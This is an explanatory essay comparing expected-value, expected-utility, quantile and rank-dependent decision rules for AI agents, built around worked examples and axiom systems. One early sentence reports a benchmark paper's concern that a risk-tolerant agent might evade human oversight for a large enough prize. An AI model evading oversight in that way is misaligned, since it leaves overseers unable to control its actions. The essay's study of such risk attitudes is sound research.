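# Should advanced AI agents maximise a quantile rather than an expected value?

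## Ranking gambles by mean, by expected utility and by quantile

An agent rarely knows exactly which outcome an action will produce. To compare two actions, it needs a rule for ranking their probability distributions over outcomes. The usual rule takes an average of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A less familiar rule takes a quantile, such as the median, which is a single point in the distribution and does not depend on how extreme the best and worst outcomes are. Two agents with the same beliefs and the same ordering of outcomes can choose opposite actions because they follow different rules.

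This matters for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, because the person who hands over a task does not see most of the gambles the agent takes. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent serves its users badly if it is bolder or more timid than their goals call for, and that a risk-tolerant agent might evade human oversight for a large enough prize. When they tested how language models choose between gambles, the 2026 models were on the whole closer to risk-neutral than their predecessors. A risk-neutral agent values a gamble at exactly its average payoff. They favour the explanation that newer models more often calculate the average payoff of each option and take the higher one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was the exception among the leading models and chose more cautiously.

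### Definitions

A gamble, or lottery, is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities, which add up to 1. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a gamble L is {x₁, p₁; …; xₙ, pₙ}, where outcome xᵢ has probability pᵢ.

The expected value, or mean, of a gamble is the probability-weighted average of the outcomes themselves:

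EV(L) = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

The mean of a gamble is the sum of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. This only makes sense if the outcomes are already numbers, such as dollars.

Expected utility adds one step. A utility function u first gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that the agent likes better, and the average then runs over those numbers:

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

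Under expected utility, the outcomes can be anything the agent cares about, including things with no natural unit. Expected value is the special case where the outcomes are amounts and u(x) is x.

The τ-quantile (τ is the Greek letter tau, and stands for a number between 0 and 1) works differently. It is the smallest value z such that the chance of getting z or less is at least τ:

Q_τ(L) = the smallest z for which P(outcome ≤ z) ≥ τ

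To find it by hand, line up the outcomes from worst to best, add up their probabilities from the bottom, and stop as soon as the running total reaches τ. The outcome at which the count stops is the τ-quantile. With τ = 0.5 it is the median. A quantile maximiser fixes one value of τ and always picks the gamble with the highest τ-quantile. The economist Charles Manski proposed the rule in 1988, and its axiomatic treatment came some two decades later, as *Spectral Aggregation of Quantile Preferences* (2026) recounts. One of those treatments, by Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, shows that the family has two well-known rules at its ends. At τ = 0 the agent compares gambles by their worst possible outcome, and at τ = 1 by their best. (A "quantilizer", despite its name, is a different thing: it draws an action at random from the top fraction of some fixed distribution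 of actions, ranked by expected utility.)

In a coin flip between 0 and 20, the running total of probability reaches 0.5 at 0, so the median is 0. An equally good convention makes it 20, and *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes* (2016) accordingly defines a lower and an upper quantile. The choice of convention matters little for most gambles, but it does matter for coin flips, which Mikaelson and colleagues used in their basic test. They offered a model a choice between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. A median maximiser would always take the sure amount under the lower convention and never under the upper one. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 switched from the gamble to the sure amount at about 9.5 tokens, which the researchers count as perfect risk neutrality, so it was not ranking these gambles by their median.

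### Three plans

Suppose an agent has to choose between three plans. Plan A pays $10 for sure. Plan B has a 60% chance of paying $12 and a 40% chance of losing $1,000. Plan C has a 1% chance of paying $10,000 and otherwise pays nothing.

| Plan | Outcomes | Mean | Median | 0.3-quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for sure | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 12 (60%) or −1,000 (40%) | −392.8 | 12 | −1,000 |
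| C | 10,000 (1%) or 0 (99%) | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The mean of plan B is 0.6 × 12 − 0.4 × 1,000, or −392.8. The mean of plan C is 0.01 × 10,000, or 100. A mean maximiser therefore chooses plan C, which yields nothing in 99 cases out of 100.

A median maximiser takes plan B. Counted from the worst outcome, that plan's cumulative probability is 0.4 at the $1,000 loss and does not reach 0.5 until the $12 gain. Its median is therefore $12, which beats the $10 from plan A. The agent accepts a 40% chance of losing $1,000 for the chance to gain $2 more than the sure thing, because the size of the loss does not affect the median when its probability is below 0.5.

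With τ = 0.3, plan B's quantile is its loss, and plan A ranks first. Most people would probably choose plan A too, but few of them would endorse the 0.3-quantile maximiser's reasoning, which gives no weight to the 10,000 in plan C and would give it none even if it were ten billion.

From this menu, the agent takes plan A if τ is at most 0.4, plan B if τ is above 0.4 and up to 0.99, and plan C if τ is above 0.99. Raising τ from 0.40 to 0.41 changes the agent's valuation of plan B from a loss of 1,000 to a gain of 12. Anyone building a quantile maximiser would have to choose τ carefully, and the right τ for one menu may be a poor choice for another.

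Changing the size of a payoff can change a mean maximiser's choice without affecting a quantile maximiser's, provided the outcomes stay in the same order. If the prize in plan C is cut from 10,000 to 500, the plan's mean drops from 100 to 5, and the mean maximiser switches to plan A. No quantile maximiser changes its choice, whatever its τ, because 500 is still the best outcome on the menu and the order of all the outcomes is unchanged. For the same reason, a quantile maximiser doesn't need a utility function when its outcomes are sums of money. *Implicit quantile preferences of the Fed and the Taylor rule* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) gives the short proof. If u is continuous and strictly increasing, the quantile of the utilities equals the utility of the quantile, so ranking by Q_τ of u(x) leads to the same choices as ranking by Q_τ of x. Averages don't have this property,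 so an expected-utility maximiser, unlike a quantile maximiser, needs to know how far apart the outcomes are.

### Expected value is not expected utility

Many complaints about agents that "maximise the expectation" are about expected value, not expected utility. An agent can maximise expected utility and still be very cautious about money. So although Plan C looks like a foolish choice for somebody who needs a little money today, that doesn't show that averaging is at fault.

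Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), which proposes training AI systems to treat resources as having diminishing marginal utility, gives the example of an AI that chooses $40 for sure over an even chance of $100 or nothing. The gamble has a mean of $50, so the AI is turning down $10 of expected value. It can still be maximising expected utility. If its utility is the square root of the money it gets, $40 has a utility of about 6.3, and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10, or 5. The AI is cautious because each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, which makes its utility function concave. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any expected-utility maximiser that is averse to risk in money must have a concave utility function.

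In fact expected utility, taken by itself, permits any of the three plans:

- An agent for which every dollar counts the same takes plan C, as before.
- An agent for which every dollar counts the same up to 20, and further dollars are worthless, takes plan A. The plans now score 10, −392.8 and 0.2.
- An agent that must have at least 12 dollars to pay for something, and cares about nothing else, takes plan B. If success has a utility of 1 and failure a utility of 0, the plans score 0, 0.6 and 0.01.

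The third agent makes the same choice as the median maximiser, so this choice alone can't distinguish them. *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) explains that an expected-utility maximiser's attitude to risk is expressed through the shape of u, while a quantile maximiser's is expressed through τ, with a higher τ meaning a greater appetite for risk.

This also makes real behaviour hard to interpret. Mikaelson and colleagues note that someone who prefers a small certain sum to a small chance of a large one may dislike risk, or may have no use for a large sum. They did not try to separate these explanations in language models. Risk neutrality is easier to infer. If a model maximises the expected amount of some good, and there is no reason to think that the good becomes more valuable the more one has of it, then the model is probably risk-neutral and is treating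 amounts as if they were utilities.

### The four axioms

Expected utility allows any of plans A, B and C, but it forbids certain patterns across several choices. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out which patterns in 1944, and their theorem is still the main argument for maximising expected utility. It concerns an agent's preferences over gambles, including gambles whose prizes are other gambles, and it rests on four axioms.

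Completeness requires that, for any two gambles, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if the agent finds gamble A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then it finds A at least as good as C.

Continuity requires that, given a good, a middling and a bad option, the agent is indifferent between getting the middling one for sure and some mixture of the other two. People sometimes object when the bad option is death, because they think no chance of dying is worth $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, despite the tiny chance of being killed.

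Independence requires that a preference between two gambles survives mixing both with the same third gamble in the same proportion, because whatever two options have in common should make no difference to the choice between them. Sensible people nonetheless violate this axiom. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a defence of the axioms, gives the example of somebody who prefers $1 million for sure to an even chance of $3 million, because they do not want to risk getting nothing. The same person prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, since now they might get nothing either way. These preferences violate independence because the second pair is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into both gambles. Much of the disagreement between defenders of expected utility and their rivals is about whether the person or the axiom is at fault.

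The theorem shows that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent always ranks gambles by the expectation of u. The function is unique except for the choice of a zero point and a unit, which are also what distinguish Celsius from Fahrenheit. The theorem leaves the content of u largely open, so it does not require an agent to maximise expected dollars or to be bold. The agent also need not calculate anything, as long as its preferences fit the pattern.

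To illustrate the axioms, we can build a utility function for the outcomes of plans A and B. We set the utility of −1,000 to 0 and the utility of 12 to 1, then ask the agent what chance of 12, with −1,000 as the alternative, would be exactly as good as 10 for sure. If the answer is 99%, the utility of 10 is 0.99. Plan B offers a 60% chance of 12, so its expected utility is 0.6, and the agent chooses plan A.

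For a median maximiser, no chance of 12 makes a mixture of 12 and −1,000 exactly as good as 10, so Continuity fails. The median of the mixture is 12 if the chance of 12 is above 50%, and −1,000 if the chance is 50% or lower, so it never equals 10.

The median maximiser satisfies Completeness and Transitivity because the median reduces every gamble to a single outcome, and outcomes are already ranked from worst to best. The essay *Median utility rather than mean?*, which argues for taking the median seriously, acknowledges that the rule satisfies these two axioms but violates Continuity and Independence, though it satisfies some weaker forms of Continuity.

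The median maximiser also violates Independence on the three-plan menu. It prefers plan B to plan A, by 12 to 10. Suppose both plans now have a 25% chance of being called off, in which case the agent gets 0. Plan A becomes a 75% chance of 10 and a 25% chance of 0, and its median is still 10. Plan B becomes a 30% chance of −1,000, a 25% chance of 0 and a 45% chance of 12. Its running total of probability is 0.30 after the loss and 0.55 after the zero, so its median is now 0. The median maximiser therefore switches to plan A, although both plans were changed in the same way.

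An expected-utility maximiser cannot switch in this way, because the change multiplies the difference in expected utility between the two plans by 0.75, which leaves its sign the same. An agent that maximises the median can switch, and so can one that maximises any other quantile with τ strictly between 0 and 1, though the example would need different numbers for those quantiles.

The failure of Independence is probably more serious than the failure of Continuity. A money pump is a sequence of offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. *Money-Pump Arguments* looks for money pumps against agents that violate each of the axioms. It finds what it regards as compelling ones for Completeness, Transitivity and Independence, but for Continuity it finds only an argument that comes close to being one. A defender of the median can perhaps dismiss the jump from 12 to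 −1,000 as an oddity of the rule, but the switch from plan B to plan A is harder to dismiss.

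## The case for quantile objectives and the axioms behind them

The median maximiser's switch from plan B to plan A violates Independence, but that makes it irrational only if rationality requires Independence. In *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, the working paper behind his 1988 article, Manski (1986) counts an agent as rational if it ranks probability distributions consistently and never ranks a dominated distribution above one that dominates it. One distribution dominates another if, for every outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of doing that well or better. Expected utility is one tightly specified model among several that meet this permissive standard.

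Manski then looked for rational rules that use only the order of outcomes, and found two. One is quantile maximisation, and the other fixes a cutoff and picks the gamble with the highest chance of an outcome above it. He calls the second rule maximising "utility mass", though "threshold rule" is a plainer name. Both rules are attractive because they need so little information, but he did not claim that either was better than expected utility.

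### Choosing with only an order

A rule is ordinal if its choices depend only on the order of the outcomes and not on the distances between them. To see how much this matters, we can score the outcomes of the three-plan menu on three scales that all put them in the same order. The first is dollars. The second takes the square root of each amount's absolute value and keeps the sign, so −1,000 becomes −31.6 and 10,000 becomes 100. The third gives the five outcomes, from worst to best, scores of −1, 0, 1, 100 and 101.

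| Plan | Mean in dollars | Mean on the square-root scale | Mean on the third scale | Median outcome in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3.2 | 1 | 10 |
| B | −392.8 | −10.6 | 59.6 | 12 |
| C | 100 | 1 | 1.01 | 0 |

An agent that averages the scores chooses plan C on the first scale, plan A on the second and plan B on the third. A median maximiser chooses plan B on all three. That may be a bad choice, but it doesn't depend on an arbitrary decision about scoring.

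Quantile maximisation requires only a ranking of outcomes, which is appealing for AI agents because nobody can state an AI's utilities on a meaningful scale. Suppose a company wants its agent to prefer a finished task to an unfinished one, and an unfinished task to a deleted customer database. The company can rank these outcomes with some confidence, but it can't say whether the deletion is fifty times or fifty thousand times as bad as the unfinished task. An expected-utility maximiser may act differently depending on the answer.

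Rostek makes the same point about careers, letter grades and online ratings. An analyst can assign numbers to such outcomes, but the predicted choice may then depend on those numbers rather than on the ranking. Even a decision maker who has the numbers may want a choice that wouldn't change if they were wrong, or one that suits a population whose members agree only that more is better. A quantile choice offers both, as long as the outcomes are ranked correctly.

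Health economists usually value treatments in quality-adjusted life years, on a scale where death is 0 and perfect health is 1. This scale is demanding because a gain from 0.2 to 0.4 has to be worth exactly as much as a gain from 0.6 to 0.8. In *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?*, Manski and Mullahy (2025) propose that planners instead maximise a quantile of welfare across the population, which requires only that welfare levels be ranked.

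The company would still have to rank every possible outcome, deciding, for example, whether a minor leak of customer data is worse than a slightly late report. But ranking outcomes is much easier than saying how much worse one is than another.

### One choice of policy

Stuart Armstrong's 2015 essay *Median utility rather than mean?* adds a practical argument. To build a utility function, people have to compare strange gambles they will never face. A median maximiser needs preferences only about situations it is likely to meet.

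Armstrong proposes that the agent make a single "ultra-choice" by working out the median result of every policy it could follow and adopting the one with the best median. He argues that Independence does not apply because the agent chooses only once. This reply seems to work only for an agent that can commit to a policy and keep to it.

The ultra-choice also helps with the objection that a median maximiser ignores small risks. Suppose each car trip without a seatbelt carries a one-in-a-million chance of death, and a person takes 20,000 trips in a lifetime. Never wearing a seatbelt then carries a total risk of about 2%. The median outcome is survival without the inconvenience of buckling up, so a median maximiser who considers seatbelts in isolation never wears one. Armstrong calls this ridiculous. But life contains many other small risks, such as crossing the road without looking, and a policy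 of accepting all of them might well carry a risk of death above 50%. A median maximiser that chooses one policy for all of them therefore takes most of the precautions. It still accepts a risk of death of just under 50%, which is imprudent, although Armstrong expects it to become more careful once its ranking also includes injuries.

A commenter on the essay imagined a policy in which the three possible outcomes are one pony, two ponies, or the conversion of the universe into paperclips. The median outcome is one pony. Armstrong worried about rare outcomes that we can tell are terrible without having experienced them. He suggested adding hypothetical choices to the agent's list until such outcomes affect the median. But someone would have to decide how many hypothetical catastrophes to add, which looks much like deciding how bad a catastrophe is.

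### Five axioms for quantile maximisation

Manski gave no axioms for the quantile rule. Rostek supplied a set in 2010, using a framework that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. The framework starts with states of the world, events (sets of states) and acts (which assign an outcome to every state), but no probabilities. An analyst sees only which acts the agent prefers and must infer its beliefs and values from those preferences.

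The first axiom, Ordering, requires a consistent ranking of all acts, which amounts to Completeness and Transitivity.

The central axiom, Pivotal Monotonicity, requires every act to have a pivotal event, on which the act yields a single outcome x. Outcomes elsewhere can change without affecting the agent's valuation of the act, as long as those above x stay at least as good as x and those below stay no better than x. Replacing x itself improves the act if and only if the new outcome is better.

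The version of plan B that might be called off is a convenient example.

| Act | Fails (30%) | Called off (25%) | Succeeds (45%) | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1,000 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Larger loss | −1,000,000 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Larger prize | −1,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Compensation if called off | −1,000 | 5 | 12 | 5 |

For a median maximiser, the pivotal event is the cancellation, although it is the least likely of the three. With τ = 0.2 the pivotal event would be the failure, and with τ = 0.8 the success. So the sure outcome that a quantile maximiser finds exactly as good as a gamble is always one of the gamble's own outcomes. For an expected-utility maximiser, it would usually fall somewhere between them.

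The Comparative Probability axiom concerns beliefs. Suppose an agent would rather get a good prize if it rains and a bad one if it snows than the other way round, with some fixed outcome in all other weather. Under the axiom, changing that fixed outcome may make the agent indifferent between the two arrangements but must not reverse its preference. An agent that violates only this axiom still maximises a quantile, but it weights events by a capacity, whose values need not add up as probabilities do.

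Non-Degeneracy requires only that the agent strictly prefers some act to some other act.

Event Continuity is a technical condition on bets with two possible outcomes. If the agent strictly prefers one such bet to another, the states must be divisible into finitely many events, each so small that adding it to one side of the comparison would not undo the preference. In practice this requires infinitely many states. *Static and Dynamic Quantile Preferences* (de Castro and Galvao, 2018) gives axioms for finitely many states and extends them to sequences of decisions.

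Rostek proves that an agent satisfies the five axioms if and only if it is a quantile maximiser. (The theorem also needs a mild condition on the set of outcomes, so that numbers can represent their order.) For any two acts f and g:

The agent prefers f to g exactly when Q_τ(u(f)) > Q_τ(u(g))

The quantiles are calculated from the agent's own probabilities. Its preferences determine a unique τ and, if τ is strictly between 0 and 1, a unique probability measure. The utility function u is only ordinal, so any strictly increasing transformation of it represents the same preferences. In the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, by contrast, preferences determine the utility function except for its zero point and unit.

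At τ = 0 and τ = 1 the beliefs are not unique. An agent that looks only at the worst possible outcome behaves the same way whether that outcome has a 1% or a 90% chance of happening.

### Recovering beliefs from choices

Savage inferred an agent's beliefs from its bets. If the agent would rather bet on event E than on event F for the same prize, it considers E more likely.

Savage's test fails for quantile maximisers. Take a median maximiser that gives E a probability of 30% and F a probability of 20%. A bet that pays $100 if E happens, and otherwise nothing, has a median of zero. So does the same bet on F. The agent is indifferent between the two bets, so the test wrongly implies that it considers E and F equally likely, and no more likely than an impossible event. For any τ-quantile maximiser, the test can sort events into only two classes, because events with a probability above 1 − τ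 look certain and all the others look impossible.

Rostek adds a third event to repair the test. Let G have a probability of 25% and overlap with neither E nor F. A bet on "E or G" has a 55% chance of winning, so its median is $100. A bet on "F or G" has a 45% chance, so its median is zero. The agent strictly prefers the first bet, and since the bets differ only in whether they include E or F, it must consider E more likely. Rostek's formal version attaches the worse outcome to the events, but the logic is the same. Comparative Probability ensures that no other choice of G would reverse the result.

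The repaired test compares only events with probabilities no greater than the smaller of τ and 1 − τ. The probability of a larger event can be found by dividing it into small events and adding up their probabilities. The method fails for an agent with τ = 0 because a bet that might lose is worth no more to that agent than a certain loss, whichever G one adds.

So an agent can violate Independence and still have coherent probabilities, even though the earlier tests that Rostek discusses would have classified a median maximiser as having no probabilistic beliefs. Separating beliefs from tastes was also an important motive for De Castro and Galvao. An auditor who knew that an agent maximised some quantile could, in principle, work out from its choices what it believes and how cautious it is.

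### Ordinality as the only axiom

A simpler route to the quantiles takes the probabilities as given. Chambers (2009), in *An axiomatization of quantiles on the domain of distribution functions*, asks which rules for summarising a distribution by a single value satisfy three conditions. The main one is ordinal covariance, which Bellini and Peri (2021), in *An axiomatization of Λ-quantiles*, write as

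T(F ∘ φ⁻¹) = φ(T(F))

Here F is the distribution, T is the rule, and φ is any continuous, strictly increasing transformation of the outcomes. Transforming every outcome and then applying the rule must give the same value as applying the rule first and then transforming the result. The mean fails this condition. For example, an even chance of 0 or 4 has a mean of 2, whose square is 4, but the squared outcomes, 0 and 16, have a mean of 8.

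The second condition, monotonicity, is that a distribution never gets a lower value than one it dominates. The third is a continuity condition, and its direction determines whether the rule is a lower or an upper quantile. Chambers shows that only quantiles satisfy all three.

Fadina, Liu and Wang (2022), in *One axiom to rule them all*, derive the same family from a single axiom. They strengthen ordinal covariance slightly by also requiring it to hold for transformations with flat stretches, which map different outcomes to the same one. Monotonicity and continuity then follow.

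An example shows why the flat stretches matter. Suppose a rule takes the median of any distribution that is spread out smoothly, and the maximum of any distribution in which some single outcome has a positive probability. A strictly increasing transformation never turns one kind of distribution into the other, so the rule satisfies ordinal covariance. But it violates monotonicity. The rule gives a number drawn evenly between 0 and 1 a value of 0.5. Capping the number at 0.9 can never increase it, yet the rule's value rises to 0.9, because the cap now has a positive probability. Chambers needs monotonicity to exclude this rule, whereas the stronger axiom excludes it on its own, because a cap is a transformation with a flat stretch.

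Fadina and colleagues first show that if a distribution has no outcomes between a and b, the rule's value can't lie inside that gap. Some increasing transformations shift every point inside the gap and no point outside it. They leave the distribution unchanged, so they must leave the rule's value unchanged too. The value must then be a quantile of the distribution, at some level. To show that the level is always the same, Fadina and colleagues return to the number drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The rule assigns it some value p, which is also its p-quantile. An increasing transformation can turn this number into any bounded distribution without gaps, and the rule's value then becomes that distribution's p-quantile. The rest of the proof extends the result to distributions with gaps.

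None of this singles out the median. Fadina and colleagues obtain the median, for distributions without gaps, only by also requiring the rule to respect transformations that reverse the order of outcomes. This requirement is strange for an agent, which has good reason to treat good and bad outcomes differently, though it might suit a statistician who wants a typical value.

Their axiom is also insufficient when it applies to preferences instead of values, because it then admits agents that minimise a quantile and agents that are indifferent between all gambles. Other assumptions must supply the preference for better outcomes, as well as the probabilities. Chambers shows in *Quantiles and Medians* that without given probabilities, ordinal covariance and monotonicity lead only to quantiles with respect to capacities. The same happens to Rostek's agent without Comparative Probability.

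Quantiles are only weakly monotonic. Suppose an improved version of plan B loses $10 where the original loses $1,000. The improved plan is never worse and often much better, but both plans have a median of $12, so a median maximiser is indifferent. Manski called this feature disagreeable and proposed a sequence of quantiles, where the second breaks ties in the first, the third breaks ties in the second, and so on. With 0.3 as the second quantile, the agent takes the improved plan. If the sequence is rich enough, the agent strictly prefers any gamble that strictly dominates another, and it still needs only an ordering of outcomes. But because the later quantiles only break ties, the agent would take the original plan and risk the $1,000 loss if that plan's median were $12.01 instead of $12.

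Axioms weaker than ordinality allow more rules. Bellini and Peri require only that a rule's value doesn't change when the distribution changes only away from that value. Together with some standard conditions, this leads to rules in which τ can vary with the outcome, provided it never rises as outcomes increase. Chambers, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Max- and min-stability under first-order stochastic dominance*, derive essentially the same class in a different way. Such a rule might use a τ of 0.5 below some target and 0.1 above it. This is more flexible than a fixed quantile, but somebody has to choose the target. Stretching the payoffs while keeping the target fixed can also change the agent's choices.

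### τ as an attitude to downside risk

Expected-utility theory usually describes attitudes to risk by the curvature of the utility function, but curvature has no meaning when utility is only ordinal. Manski and Rostek therefore compare cumulative probabilities. They call one gamble riskier than another if, for some crossing point, it is at least as likely as the other to fall below any level under that point and at least as likely to exceed any level above it.

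By this definition plan B is riskier than plan A, with the crossing point at $10. Plan B has a 40% chance of ending up at $10 or less, so agents switch from plan A to plan B once τ passes 0.4. Similarly, for any two gambles whose distributions cross once, raising τ can move an agent from the safer gamble to the riskier one, but never the other way.

The value of τ ranks any two quantile maximisers by their attitude to risk, even if they disagree about which outcomes are good. The ranking is the same for large and small gambles and does not depend on the agents' wealth. Expected utility offers no such general ranking, since one agent's utility function can be more sharply curved than another's for small sums and less so for large ones. In this sense τ fully measures a quantile maximiser's attitude to risk, and De Castro and Galvao see an advantage in replacing a whole function with a single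 number.

τ ranks the agents completely, but the definition does not rank all gambles. The cumulative probabilities of plans B and C cross more than once, so neither is riskier than the other. Agents with a τ of at most 0.4 prefer plan C, because its quantile is 0 and plan B's is −1,000. Those with a τ above 0.4 and up to 0.99 prefer plan B, and those above 0.99 go back to plan C. The most cautious and the boldest agents agree with each other, and the ones in the middle disagree with both.

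The τ-quantile is also the best single forecast of a gamble's outcome for someone who weights overestimates against underestimates in the ratio 1 − τ to τ. With τ = 0.2, overestimating by a dollar is four times as bad as underestimating by a dollar. Manski suggests thinking of a quantile maximiser as an agent that replaces each gamble with such a forecast and picks the gamble with the highest forecast.

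The worst-case rule at τ = 0 is called maxmin, and the best-case rule at τ = 1 is called maxmax. Both are ordinal, but an unlikely outcome can decide the choice. Rostek remarks that a maxmin agent would not invest or drive. The traditional compromise is a weighted average of the worst and best outcomes, which is not ordinal and still ignores everything in between. Intermediate quantiles remain ordinal and are less sensitive to extremes. They also exist for gambles whose tails are so heavy that they have no mean.

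A low τ makes the agent averse to "downside risk" only in the sense that it cares more about the chance of falling short, not about how far it falls. An agent with τ = 0.3 is indifferent between a 25% chance of losing $1,000 and a 25% chance of losing $1 billion, if both gambles otherwise pay $10. Rostek accepts that the rule should not be used where the spread of outcomes is a concern, and that it gives no reason to diversify.

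In her model of prescription drug insurance, every expected-utility maximiser with a concave utility function over money buys full cover at a fair price. Among quantile maximisers, only those with τ = 0 do so, and some buy no cover at all. A quantile maximiser protects itself against a year as bad as its τ-quantile outcome, and has no reason to pay for protection against anything worse.

### What the axioms justify

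Some people do seem to maximise a quantile. De Castro, Galvao, Noussair and Qiao (2020) fitted quantile and expected utility models to people's choices between pairs of lotteries, and also had them pick a decision rule from a menu. The quantile model did better for some participants. This evidence about human behaviour leaves open whether an AI agent should do the same.

A representation theorem can't settle by itself whether an agent should maximise a quantile. It shows that the axioms and the rule pick out the same behaviour, so the axioms support the rule only as far as they are independently convincing. Ordering, Comparative Probability and Non-Degeneracy are fairly uncontroversial, and an expected-utility maximiser with coherent beliefs also satisfies them. Event Continuity is mostly technical. But it is hard to see why anyone would accept Pivotal Monotonicity unless they already wanted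 to choose by a quantile. It requires the agent to ignore how bad the bad outcomes are, which is what critics of the rule object to. Rostek's theorem therefore gives little reason to maximise a quantile, though it is very informative about agents that do.

Chambers's theorem comes closer to a justification. If a designer knows only the order of outcomes, and wants a rule that values every gamble and respects dominance, the choice is essentially limited to the quantiles. Most people who build AI agents, though, probably also know roughly how far apart the outcomes are. The company in the earlier example can't say exactly how much worse the deleted database is than the unfinished task, but it knows that this gap is far larger than the gap between an unfinished task and a finished one. A quantile rule ignores that knowledge, and it seems wasteful to discard it just because it is imprecise.

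A designer who can only rank outcomes can still keep Independence. The threshold rule needs just a ranking and one cutoff. Manski notes, following the economist Kenneth Arrow, that it is a special case of expected utility, with a utility of 1 above the cutoff and 0 otherwise, so it satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Chambers's theorem excludes it because the cutoff treats one outcome as special. For instance, the agent that needed at least $12 took plan B, but if all payoffs double and the cutoff stays at $12, it takes plan A. An agent with a definite task may well have a natural cutoff, such as whether the task got done. But the threshold rule is no safer than the median on this menu, because it treats missing the cutoff by $2 and missing it by $1,012 as equally bad.

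The axioms also provide no basis for choosing τ. Rostek's τ is unique only in that an agent's existing preferences reveal it. Manski saw no compelling theoretical reason to treat even the median as the neutral case, and Manski and Mullahy also decline to single it out. The designer of an AI agent has no existing preferences to infer τ from, so they would have to pick a value.

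## Rank-dependent utility as a middle position

Rank-dependent utility lies between expected utility and the quantile rules. It weights the utility of each outcome according to the outcome's rank as well as its probability. An agent can then give the worst outcomes extra weight and still respond to the size of the good ones.

### Building the formula

Suppose utility is linear in dollars, and a coin flip pays $100 or nothing. Its expected utility is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 100, or 50. We get the same number if we start from the worst outcome and add the possible improvement times its probability: 0 + 0.5 × (100 − 0).

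In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, the philosopher Lara Buchak changes this second version only by multiplying the improvement by r(0.5) instead of 0.5. The weighting function r turns the chance of doing at least this well into a decision weight. It never decreases, and it satisfies r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. With r(p) = p², the coin flip is worth 0 + 0.25 × 100 = 25.

When there are more than two outcomes, the agent lines them up from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, and climbs one step at a time:

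RDU(L) = u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

Here Pᵢ is the chance of getting xᵢ or something better. Buchak's example is a gamble that pays $1 with 50% probability, and $2 or $4 with 25% probability each. The agent is sure to get at least $1, with a 50% chance of at least $1 more and a 25% chance of another $2 beyond that. With r(p) = p², the gamble scores 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.0625 × 2 = 1.375, although its mean is 2.

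On the three-plan menu, with linear utility and r(p) = p², the scores are:

- Plan A: 10
- Plan B: −1,000 + r(0.6) × 1,012 = −1,000 + 0.36 × 1,012 = −635.68
- Plan C: 0 + r(0.01) × 10,000 = 0.0001 × 10,000 = 1

The agent takes plan A. It rejects plan B because the loss is large, and it rejects plan C because r shrinks a 1% chance to a weight of 0.01%. The size of the prize in plan C still matters, because the agent would switch to plan C if the prize rose above $100,000.

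A weighting function that curves upwards, like p², makes an agent cautious, and the shape of the curve determines how cautious. If r(p) is p raised to some power k, the agent takes plan A when k is above 1.5 and plan C when it is below. It does not take plan B for any k. With linear utility, taking plan B requires r(0.6) to be above 0.998 and r(0.01) to be below 0.0012, so r must be almost flat near p = 0 and almost at its maximum by p = 0.6.

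### The mean and the quantiles in one family

If r(p) = p, the formula is expected utility. It gives the τ-quantile if r(p) is 0 for every p up to 1 − τ and 1 for every p above it. The agent then counts each improvement in full as long as its chance of doing at least that well is above 1 − τ, and ignores all further improvements. For the median, r jumps from 0 to 1 just above 0.5. Plan B offers a 60% chance of reaching $12, so the improvement of 1,012 counts in full and the plan scores 12.

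Expected shortfall belongs to the same family. It is the average of the worst τ share of outcomes, and people in finance also call it conditional value at risk. Its weighting function is 0 up to 1 − τ and then rises in a straight line to 1:

r(p) = (p − (1 − τ)) / τ for p above 1 − τ

With τ = 0.5, r(0.6) is 0.2, so plan B scores −1,000 + 0.2 × 1,012, or −797.6. Averaging the worst half of plan B gives the same score. That half consists of the 40% chance of losing $1,000 and 10 percentage points of the chance of winning $12, so its average is (0.4 × −1,000 + 0.1 × 12) / 0.5, or −797.6. If the loss grew to a million dollars, the expected shortfall would drop to about −800,000, while the median would stay at 12. But expected shortfall depends only on the worse half of the distribution, so plan C scores 0 however large its prize.

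Armstrong's *Mean of quantiles* (2015), a short follow-up to his essay on the median, proposes another compromise. The agent averages the lower quartile, the median and the upper quartile. This makes r a step function with three equal steps, just above 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. For plan B the three quantiles are −1,000, 12 and 12, which average about −325.

| Rule (linear utility) | r(0.6) | r(0.01) | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Choice |
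|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.6 | 0.01 | 10 | −392.8 | 100 | C |
| r(p) = p² | 0.36 | 0.0001 | 10 | −635.68 | 1 | A |
| Median | 1 | 0 | 10 | 12 | 0 | B |
| Expected shortfall, τ = 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 10 | −797.6 | 0 | A |
| Mean of three quartiles | 0.667 | 0 | 10 | −325.3 | 0 | A |

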